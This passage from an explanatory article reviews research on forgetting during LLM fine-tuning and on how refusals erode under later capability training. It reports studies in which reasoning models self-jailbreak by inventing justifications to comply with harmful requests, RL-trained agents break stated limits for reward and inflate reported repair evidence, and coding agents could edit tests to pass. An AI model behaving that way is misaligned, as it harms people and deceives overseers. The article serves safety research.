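RL with a 0-or-1 reward moves the model towards this proportional solution. It samples from the current model and raises the probability of the right answers, so common right answers get more reinforcement than rare ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the process converges to the model with the smallest $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$ among those that are always right. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the theorem explains why RL tends towards this model but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

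Their experiments measure the other direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$, averaged over prompts from the new task. In the toy case this is infinite for both solutions, because neither gives A any probability. A real model always gives A a little. If both solutions give A 1%, and the imitation solution also gives B 1%, the divergence is 2.09 nats for the proportional solution and 3.25 for the imitation solution. The ranking stays the same, and the proportional split is still the closest possible to the old model when A is fixed at 1%.

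### How well the divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues report that the divergence predicts forgetting with $R^2 = 0.96$ in a small image classifier, meaning that a quadratic curve accounts for 96% of the variation. They used a classifier because running RL on language models to convergence hundreds of times would have taken too much compute. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits, counting any label of the same parity as the digit as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and tested how much it had forgotten about clothes. In the language models, a quadratic fit gave a lower $R^2$ of 0.71, and they attribute the difference to noise in the estimates.

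In the small network, the direction of the KL divergence made little difference, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 for $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$. Other measures had lower $R^2$ values, at 0.34 to 0.58 for various measures of the size of the weight changes and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in internal activations.

Runs that change the output more may also differ in other ways, so a good fit could still be a coincidence. A further experiment makes that less likely. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the old network's output, and used it for SFT. This forgot even less than RL did. SFT on data from an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In this setting, forgetting depended on the distribution that the network learned rather than on the training algorithm. They acknowledge that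 it is still unclear why a shift on new prompts should hurt performance on old ones.

### Training on the model's own responses

RL differs from SFT in two obvious respects. It trains on the model's own responses, and it pushes down the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these with four training objectives on the chemistry questions:

| Source of responses | Raises right responses only | Also pushes down wrong ones |
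|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples responses from the current model and trains on the correct ones. SimPO is a preference loss that compares right and wrong responses. At the same accuracy, the two methods that used the model's own responses, one of which was 1–0 Reinforce, caused less forgetting and changed the model less. Making wrong responses less likely made little difference.

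*Retaining by Doing* reaches the same conclusion with larger models and different tasks. It trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to make a target number from a list of numbers. The SFT responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper also tested REINFORCE, a classical RL algorithm that doesn't use GRPO's advantage estimate. Each result in the table shows the change on the trained task, followed by the average change on all the others, in percentage points.

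| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | +17.8 / −7.7 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +7.5 / +0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |
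| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | +5.7 / −2.9 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +11.9 / +0.1 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO in most cases but caused similarly little forgetting, so the advantage estimate doesn't explain why old abilities survive. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also didn't change the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. The remaining explanation is that both methods use on-policy data.

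Some of the SFT losses are probably changes in default behaviour. The Llama model's win rate in a chat test fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, a number puzzle. A drop to zero suggests that the model now answers every prompt like a number puzzle, and changing the prompt might partly reverse this.

### One mode or several

These results contradict the common expectation that RL should forget more than SFT, which *Retaining by Doing* tries to explain. Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal model for the task. SFT on examples from $\pi^*$ minimises the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, while RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. (Both compare the model with the ideal one, whereas *RL's Razor* compares it with the old one.) Forward KL heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something the ideal model would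 write, so a model trained with SFT should spread out to cover everything. Reverse KL penalises only what the model itself writes, so a model trained with RL can settle on one good region and abandon the rest, which is why RL would be expected to forget more.

A one-dimensional simulation shows when this expectation holds. The ideal distribution has two peaks, or modes: an old one that represents prior knowledge and a new one that represents the task. If the model is a single bell curve that starts on the old mode, it can only reach the new one by leaving the old one or stretching. By the time its overlap with the new mode has grown by 0.9, the model has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old mode under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, so forward KL forgets less in this case, as expected.

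The result changes if the model has two bell curves of its own, one roughly on the old mode and another some distance from the new one. Under reverse KL, the model samples from both. Samples from the old curve already fit, so that curve changes little, while the other moves to the new mode. Under forward KL, all the samples come from the new mode. The model stretches towards them and then takes probability away from the old curve, losing 0.12 of the old overlap for the same gain. With a learning rate 15 times smaller, forward KL never reached the new mode.

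A language model that can already chat, translate and write code is more like the model with two bell curves. But this is an intuition from bell curves, not a derivation for neural networks. RL also lost its advantage as the new mode moved further away. When the distance grew from 3 units to between 4 and 6, the model trained with reverse KL began to forget as well.

### Where the divergence fails as a predictor

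The same study tested the law from *RL's Razor* and found a correlation of only 0.52 between $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$ and forgetting. This is not quite a fair test, because it pools tasks whose divergences range from 0.4 to more than 1,200, while the law is about runs on the same task. The study also gives divergences for two models on each of three tasks. GRPO had the smallest divergence and forgot the least in all six cases, but when two kinds of SFT were compared, the one with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six. The divergence thus separates RL from SFT well, but it may not predict which of two SFT runs will forget more.

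The theory does not easily explain the results of Self-SFT, which samples five responses per prompt from the initial model and trains on the correct ones for two epochs. In the toy case, this gives the proportional solution, which should be as close to the initial model as any always-correct model can be. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Instead of staying close to the initial model, it had moved far away, with a divergence of 39.3 compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

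A likely explanation is that the model learned the particular responses rather than the distribution they came from. SFT keeps raising the probability of the same few texts, even after the model answers correctly. GRPO samples new responses throughout training and stops updating on a prompt once every attempt is correct. If this explanation is correct, a fixed set of the model's own initial responses isn't enough to limit forgetting, and new ones have to be sampled as the model changes.

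Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, once with SFT and once with RL. They searched for the model's circuit, meaning the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that it needs to answer the questions. The SFT model kept about 52% of the original circuit's 297 heads, and the RL model kept about 68%. The RL model also retained more of its old abilities, although its outputs had diverged further from the original model's than the SFT model's had.

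This is evidence that output divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting, but it isn't a direct test of the law. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, while the law concerns divergence on the new one. They also started RL from the SFT checkpoint, so the experiment shows what RL does after SFT rather than in place of it. They searched for the heads separately in each model, and even two searches of the same model might not find exactly the same heads. Because the evidence comes from only one model of 3 billion parameters, the circuit explanation is little more than a reasonable hypothesis.

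### The data or the algorithm

Zhang and colleagues argue instead that how much a model forgets depends mostly on the distribution of its training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT on three kinds of data.

| Training | New problems | MATH-500 | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| GRPO | 49.3 | 64.8 | 80.5 |
| SFT, answers only | 30.3 | 26.4 | 57.2 |
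| SFT, reasoning by GPT-4o | 45.0 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| SFT, reasoning by the GRPO-trained model | 53.4 | 66.4 | 80.0 |

A model trained with SFT on the GRPO-trained model's reasoning learned more than the GRPO-trained model did and forgot almost nothing. The methods ranked similarly in the jigsaw experiments. SFT on answers alone caused the most forgetting, but part of the loss came from formatting errors. For example, when asked to locate an object in a picture, the models often returned a bare list of numbers, as in a jigsaw answer, instead of the expected labelled format.

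To explain the order, Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same first-order approximation that gives the interference between two losses. A training step of size $\eta$ on a new example $u$ changes the log-probability of an old example $v$ by about

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v).$$

The dot product is symmetric, so learning $u$ affects $v$ as much as learning $v$ affects $u$. If pretraining on $v$ made $u$ more likely, then training on $u$ should also make $v$ more likely. The GRPO-trained model's reasoning had low perplexity under the original model, which means the original model already assigned it fairly high probability. GPT-4o's reasoning had higher perplexity.

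The argument is incomplete because low perplexity shows that pretraining as a whole made a text likely, but not which old abilities contributed. A likely text could still conflict with one of those abilities.

The two accounts overlap, because training on likely text generally changes a model less. *RL's Razor* also found that SFT on data from an RL-trained model causes as little forgetting as RL. In practice, developers can measure perplexity before training, but they need a trained checkpoint to measure the divergence. Neither account implies that SFT must cause forgetting.

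### Long RL runs

RL still causes some forgetting, especially in long runs. After the 27,360 steps of jigsaw training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored lower on nearly all of 11 older benchmarks, by up to about two points, even though training included a KL penalty. These losses are small compared with those from SFT, but they could add up over several such stages. InstructGPT's much larger losses in reading comprehension also came from RL, although with a learned reward model.

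This is expected under both accounts. On-policy training limits how far each update moves the model, but a pure correctness reward doesn't limit the total distance, and nothing protects skills that the reward doesn't measure once the model starts to drift. A long RLVR stage needs the same regression tests as SFT, and some developers mix in earlier data to avoid losing earlier skills.

### Making SFT more on-policy

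The simplest way to limit drift in SFT is to use fresher responses. *Retaining by Doing* tested iterative SFT, in which the model generates new responses at the start of each epoch and trains on the correct ones, on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on instruction following and general knowledge, with little or no forgetting. However, it needed several rounds of sampling, a way to check the responses, and a model that was already right some of the time.

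For tasks the model can't yet do, a short RL run may produce usable SFT data. Zhang and colleagues stopped RL on the jigsaw task after one epoch, when accuracy was still below 5%, and paired the model's own reasoning with the correct answers. SFT on this data reached about the same accuracy as the full RL run and caused much less forgetting than SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning. The model's reasoning mostly came from failed attempts, so it may not have supported the correct answers. This is probably worth checking for a model that needs to explain its steps, such as a study assistant.

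In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) train without a checker. They run ordinary SFT once, save ten checkpoints along the way, and use each checkpoint to generate an answer to every training prompt. They then train a fresh copy of the original model on a mixture that gives a quarter of the weight to the reference answers and the rest to the checkpoints' answers. This model scored 62.8% on the MATH benchmark, against 62.4% for ordinary SFT, so the method did not reduce accuracy on the new task, and its answers stayed more varied. Khan and colleagues still rate RL higher for retention. The method also requires a second training run and ten sets of responses, and some of those responses are wrong.

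Their explanation for forgetting in ordinary SFT is less convincing than their method. They argue that the model loses old abilities as it moves away from its fixed labels, which raises the loss on held-out examples. But in their own measurements, the held-out loss was lowest at step 1,000 of 5,000. By then, accuracy on ARC-C, a set of science questions, had already fallen from 66.9% to 52.3%, about two thirds of its total decline. Most of the decline came while the held-out loss was still improving, so developers can't rely on that loss to decide when to stop training.

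### Reweighting tokens and penalising drift

Developers who have to train on responses the model didn't write can change the loss instead. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute forgetting to "confident conflicts", which are tokens where the model is nearly certain of one continuation but the training example has another. Such tokens are common in outside data but rare in the model's own responses. When the team left out of the loss the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy (a measure of the model's uncertainty), most of the forgetting disappeared.

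Their full method, EAFT, multiplies each token's loss by a weight between 0 and 1,

$$\tilde H_t = \frac{H_t}{\log 20},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens. If the model gives 98% to one token and 2% to the one in the example, the weight is about 0.03. If it finds 20 tokens equally likely, the weight is 1.

Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 mathematics examples and compared EAFT with ordinary SFT, SFT with a KL penalty, and three other methods that reweight training by the model's probabilities. The table gives the average mathematics score after training, followed by the change in general ability.

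| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.3 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| SFT | 69.4 / −4.6 | 66.5 / −3.2 | 40.1 / −6.0 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 69.0 / −1.5 | 53.6 / −3.9 | 36.7 / −6.1 |
| FLOW | 69.2 / −2.0 | 65.4 / −2.4 | 40.4 / −5.2 |
| DFT | 63.5 / −3.0 | 55.3 / −4.1 | 36.4 / −8.4 |
| TALR | 64.4 / −4.9 | 59.5 / −4.9 | 40.0 / −5.1 |
| EAFT | 69.3 / −1.0 | 65.5 / −1.1 | 39.4 / −3.9 |

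EAFT lowered mathematics scores by at most one point, about the value of a single problem, because two of the three tests are competition papers with only 30 problems each. It reduced the losses in general ability, but the GLM model still lost 3.9 points.

The formula suggests a larger drawback for other kinds of training. EAFT treats a conflict that damages the model the same way as one that the developers want to create. If the study assistant would confidently begin to answer a question about nerve agents, but the new example begins with a refusal, the first token of the refusal gets almost no weight. The method suits mathematics, where the model mostly needs to learn new reasoning, but it could prevent training from correcting firm mistakes or changing firm habits.

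In this table, the KL penalty reduced the gain from fine-tuning more when the model had more to learn. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was already good at the tests, and ordinary SFT improved it by only 1.1 points. The penalty reduced that gain by 0.4 points and prevented most of the loss of general ability. The 32-billion-parameter model had 22.7 points to gain, and the penalty removed more than half of that gain without reducing forgetting. A fixed penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point however far it needs to move, so it holds back learning more when the task requires a larger change.

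The KL penalty has less of a downside in RL, but it also does less to prevent forgetting, because on-policy training already limits drift. *Retaining by Doing* found similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting with and without the penalty in most of its runs. Developers may still want it as protection against an unreliable reward model.

### Lower learning rates

Lowering the learning rate adds nothing to the training method, yet it reduces forgetting surprisingly well in some settings. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT at the common rate of $10^{-5}$ and at $10^{-6}$. The lower rate raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on iGSM, a synthetic set of school mathematics problems, from 18.4% to 93.0%. The model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 57.1% to 49.6%, whereas at the common rate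 it fell by more than half.

Lowering the learning rate can hurt performance on the new task much more for other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, lowering the rate for Self-SFT from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced forgetting, but the model performed worse on the new task than it did at the higher rate, even with ten epochs instead of two. The low rate in that experiment is the ordinary rate in the other, so whether a rate is low depends on the model, the batch size and the data.

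This also weakens some of the comparisons between SFT and RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tried no SFT learning rate below $10^{-5}$ for their language models, and Zhang and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for SFT on the jigsaws but $10^{-6}$ for GRPO. A lower rate for SFT might have closed part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since SFT on different data at the same rate also gave very different losses.

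### Moving anchors

Wang and colleagues developed their own method, Anchored Learning, to avoid the constant pull of a fixed KL penalty. They first run ordinary SFT and freeze the result, $p_{\text{sft}}$. Then they start again from the original model and train it towards a series of nearby targets. In one version, the target in round $t$ is a mixture of the current model and the SFT model,

$$q^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\theta^{(t)}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{sft}}.$$

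The default version mixes logits instead of probabilities, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and five rounds. For the mixture of probabilities, each target stays within a known distance of the current model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q^{(t)}\,\|\,p_{\theta^{(t)}}\bigr) \le \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{sft}}\,\|\,p_{\theta^{(t)}}\bigr).$$

With Anchored Learning, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 93.6% on iGSM, slightly above SFT at the low learning rate, and kept a general score of 53.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.2 points lower on the task than with low-rate SFT and 2.4 points higher in general ability, though it still ended 5.8 points below the original model. Anchored Learning therefore sacrifices little performance on the new task, but it takes roughly 1.5 to 2 times the training time and memory of SFT for a moderate improvement over lowering the learning rate.

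It isn't clear why the method works. If the model matched every target exactly, the original model's share would halve each round, leaving about 3% after five rounds. The final model would then behave almost like the SFT model on the training prompts, and the law from *RL's Razor* would predict almost the same amount of forgetting. Either the model never reaches its targets, so that the method amounts to partial SFT, or forgetting depends on the path training takes as well as on where the model ends up. Comparing how far the two models diverge from the original on the new task would help decide between these explanations.

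### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters restrict the weights directly. The developers freeze each weight matrix $W$ and train a small correction, so that the model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 16$, this leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. The saving in memory is the usual reason to use adapters, but the restriction also rules out many of the changes that full fine-tuning could make.

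The same restriction also limits how well the adapter can learn the new task. If the best update to a matrix needs more than $r$ independent directions, the adapter can only approximate it. This may not matter for a new tone or answer format, but it could for a large body of chemistry. A higher $r$ loosens the limit but can also allow more forgetting.

A low rank also gives only limited protection against forgetting. *RL's Razor* found that every method it tested produced full-rank updates, including the RL runs that forgot little, so high rank doesn't by itself cause forgetting. When Palit and colleagues removed just the largest component of each update, which has rank one, their model recovered most of the facts it seemed to have lost. Even the smallest adapter could learn a similar component. Adapters do have a practical advantage over the other methods, because developers who keep the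 correction separate from $W$ can switch it off and get the old model back exactly, although they lose the new skill.

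## Whether safety behaviour survives later capability training

Suppose a study assistant has learned to decline questions about nerve agents, and its developers then train it for weeks on equations. The new data contain no questions of this kind, so any change in the assistant's refusals is a side effect. The size of that change depends on the kind of later training and on whether the new objective ever rewards the opposite of the old behaviour.

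### Fine-tuning on harmless instructions

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models that already refused most harmful requests on public datasets of ordinary instructions or image conversations, for one epoch each. The figures are the percentage of the models' responses to harmful requests that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Model and dataset | Before | After |
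|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

After later training, harmful requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to be answered than other harmful requests, so an overall refusal rate can hide a serious loss in one category.

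Newer models have the same problem. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) started from models that refused every harmful request in its test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, they complied with more than half of the requests, even when the researchers chose the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Compliance rose further with random examples, so gradient conflict matters, but minimising it isn't enough to preserve refusals. This is roughly what the curvature argument predicts for a model whose safety training has converged.

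The content of the new data also matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models on their own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, which left them much less harmful than training on the human-written answers did. With the Dolly questions, safety improved after one epoch but ended slightly below its original level after more training. The update procedure was the same in both cases, so most of the damage came from learning unfamiliar text, which is consistent with the KL account.

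### SFT on long reasoning traces

Developers often teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on long worked solutions from a stronger model. Of the kinds of fine-tuning that use harmless data, this seems to damage safety behaviour the most. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three public reasoning models with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen instruction-tuned model that all three started from. The Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful prompts, compared with 29.5% for LIMO, 50.7% for DeepSeek's distilled model and 60.4% for s1.1.

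The models that had gained most on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, were also the most harmful. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but the amount of training data isn't the main cause, since s1.1 was trained on only about 1,000 examples. The figures also include some mild cases, such as a question in the paper that asks for a Spanish swear word.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found larger changes in a wider range of models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The original models complied with less than 5% of 313 harmful prompts, while their reasoning versions complied with 60% to 95%. The threshold for compliance was low (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), so these rates are not directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' figures.

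A model can learn to reason without becoming unsafe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found signs that post-training and distillation systematically degrade safety, yet the three safest models were all reasoning models. The more likely cause of the degradation is reasoning data with no examples of reasoning about safety, though comparing finished models can't prove this.

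### The case that RLVR preserves safety

On-policy training changes a model less than SFT on outside data, so RLVR should also weaken refusals less. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that RLVR can improve reasoning while maintaining or improving safety, and they support it with a theorem and experiments.

The theorem treats each response as following one of a finite number of token paths, which are roughly lines of reasoning. For a given prompt, path $r$ leads to a correct answer with probability $g(r)$ and to a safe one with probability $s(r)$. Training changes how often the model takes each path but not these two probabilities. RLVR with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then has the optimum

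$$p^\star(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, w(r)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}, \qquad w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta},$$

so the paths that earn more reward become more common. The change in the safety rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^\star}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

If success and safety are statistically independent across the starting model's paths, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

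Suppose the study assistant refuses a borderline chemistry request 90% of the time. The checker never rewards a refusal, but it rewards 20% of complying answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, each complying path gets a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and each refusal a weight of 1, so refusals fall from 90% to about 55%. If the checker rewards no response to this prompt, refusals stay at 90%.

Cho and colleagues also bound how much a rate can change when independence fails. The bound is the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence between the new and old path distributions. In the example it is 1.17, which is uninformative because a rate can't change by more than 1.

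A mathematics run easily satisfies the independence condition because it contains no requests for nerve agents, and so no reward on those prompts that could correlate with safety. But the theorem optimises the distribution for each prompt separately. In a real network, training on mathematics changes the same weights that determine how the model responds to requests for nerve agents, which is how SFT on harmless data weakens safety behaviour. Because the theorem omits this effect, the case for RLVR rests on the experiments.

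Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two SFT models with their starting checkpoints on five sets of harmful prompts. One automatic judge rated severity from 0 to 4, and another classified each response as harmful or not. Averaged over models and prompts, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The table gives the percentages for the largest set, which has 1,000 prompts.

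| Starting model | Later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
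| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.9 | 50.3 |

The average rate on these prompts fell only because of the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had little safety behaviour to lose. The rate rose in the other four runs. Three of the six runs began from models without instruction tuning, so they are weak tests of whether safety training survives.

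For the 32-billion-parameter model, the 5.8-point increase is about four standard errors. The model's average severity score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. On the four smaller sets, its harmful rate changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction. These results come from a single training run, so it's unclear whether a repeat would give the same result.

The comparison with SFT isn't matched either. The SFT models were trained on different data, and s1.1 gained more than 22 points of average reasoning accuracy in Huang and colleagues' tests, while Cho and colleagues describe the gains from RLVR as modest. A model that learns less during training usually forgets less. Cho and colleagues also tested every model with a minimal prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking, without a system message, so a deployed assistant could behave differently.

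Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model, RLVR raised the rate of harmful responses by 5.8 points, while the two SFT runs raised it by 17.6 and 40.4. RLVR on mathematics or code probably damages refusals much less than SFT on long traces, but the evidence doesn't show that it leaves them intact.

Yong and Bach's results are harder to reconcile with this. They list UniReason and Nemotron, which they describe as trained only with RL, among the models that reason their way into harmful answers. However, if either model started RL from a checkpoint already trained on distilled traces, it may have lost its refusals before RL began.

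### RL when breaking a rule pays

Cho and colleagues' formula also implies that RLVR should erode safety when unsafe paths earn more reward than safe ones. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks with this property and trained Qwen3.5-4B on them with GRPO. In one task, the model completes computing jobs under instructions that limit its requests to an external service. Nothing stops the model from exceeding the limit, and doing so gets more work done. Every task can be completed within the rules, and Shen checked that some violation earns more reward than the best compliant strategy.

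Training on the task reward increased both real work and violations. When only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, the model still broke the limit to make a profit in 97.9% of attempts on the external-service task after 128 updates. In another task, where the model must repair software and publish evidence that it works, the reported score approached its maximum while the model did less actual repair.

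Some violations appeared in tasks where the starting model had shown none, but the behaviour may not have been entirely new. The comparison for one task used 36 attempts, and a model that breaks the rule 5% of the time would show no violations in that many attempts about one time in six.

Shen's results don't contradict Cho and colleagues'. Shen's tasks aren't ordinary mathematics problems, the violations involve breaking stated limits rather than complying with harmful requests, and Shen designed the conflict. Similar conflicts can still arise in practice. For example, a coding agent that can edit its tests may be able to raise its score without fixing the program.

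Shen's remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the record of the run contains a violation. If the best violation earns 0.8 and the best compliant strategy earns 0.5, the penalty must exceed 0.3 to make compliance optimal. On 32 unseen tasks whose evidence requirements changed along the way, the penalty raised the share completed without violations from 53.1% to 89.1%, and models trained with and without it did all of the real work. The penalty only partly removed violations that the model had already learned, so it is more effective when added before training than afterwards.

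### Why refusals are so easy to lose

Safety training may act mainly on the first few tokens of a response, as Qi and others found in earlier research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). Because a model that refuses usually does so in its first words, it can satisfy its safety training by changing how responses open. Most responses in harmless instruction data start helping immediately, so training on them makes helpful openings more likely on all prompts, including harmful ones. Safety training has done little to change what comes after such an opening.

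This would explain why so little data can damage or restore refusals. Zheng and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to s1.1's training data, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and its reasoning scores didn't fall.

Related evidence suggests that models can learn to act safely without getting better at recognising what is safe. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek's distilled models safety SFT and then safety RL. The models became less likely to give harmful answers at each stage, but they didn't get better at judging whether a given answer was safe. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version got steadily worse at this, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version stayed close to random guessing. Another model supplied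 the correct labels, so some of the apparent errors may be that model's mistakes.

Another explanation is that refusal and helpfulness use some of the same weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* cites Wei and others, who found that refusals depend on sparse regions of the network. If ordinary helpful answers also depend on those regions, training for helpfulness will change the regions even when no example mentions safety. The paper also describes an "elasticity" effect, in which a model quickly returns towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used so much more data than safety training. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

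Reasoning models can also generate justifications for complying with harmful requests, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. For example, when a user asks how to steal customers' card details from a shop, a model's reasoning may include a statement that this is illegal, followed by a suggestion, with no basis in the prompt, that the user might be a security professional. The model then helps. Such excuses appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful responses, depending on the model. Their most typical phrases, such as "maybe the user", did not occur in s1.1's training data.

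To test whether the excuses matter, Yong and Bach stopped the model after each one and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They compared the model's activations after the original and rewritten sentences. The excuses moved the model towards compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the rewritten sentences had almost no effect. When they strengthened the harmfulness-related activations after an excuse, the model started refusing again.

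But the excuses are only part of the explanation. The activations of s1.1 pointed strongly towards compliance at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, while those of its starting model pointed the other way. After training on the 50 safety examples, about 37% of the safe responses still contained excuses, so the model seems to have become less compliant in general rather than stopped making excuses.

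Yong and Bach also argue that reasoning models keep their knowledge of what is harmful, because the models classified 95% to 99% of the test prompts as unsafe. This is weak evidence, since all the prompts were harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The reasoning is better evidence, because in more than 85% of the cases where the models made excuses, they correctly identified the request as harmful in their reasoning.

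### Admitting that a question has no answer

Training with a mathematics reward affects a model's refusals of harmful requests and its admissions of ignorance differently, even though the two can look alike. An ordinary mathematics run contains no harmful requests, but on every problem the model can either guess or say that it doesn't know. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a guess with even a tiny chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

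Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with RL on about 40,000 competition problems. They then tested the models on questions that had no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing, with prompts that told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The behaviour was weak to begin with, and two of the four models had never had instruction tuning, so RL was partly preventing a habit from developing and only partly removing one.

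Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that answer to unanswerable problems to 85%. Its rate on unanswerable factual questions also rose, from 9% to 99%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems, but stayed at 72% on MATH-500. A smaller mathematics model learned almost nothing from the 10% mixture and needed one with 30% unanswerable problems.

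Some loss of accuracy is built into this reward. Let $u$ be the probability that a question has no answer and $p$ the model's chance of solving it if it has one. Saying "I don't know" earns $u$ on average and guessing earns $(1-u)p$, so admitting ignorance pays better when

$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

A model that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and has learned only that 10% are unanswerable, should give up whenever its chance of solving a problem is below about 11%. It would then miss the few hard problems it might have solved. Song and colleagues also found that about 13% of the unanswerable questions in a sample they checked were faulty. Training on such questions could teach the model to give up on problems it could solve.

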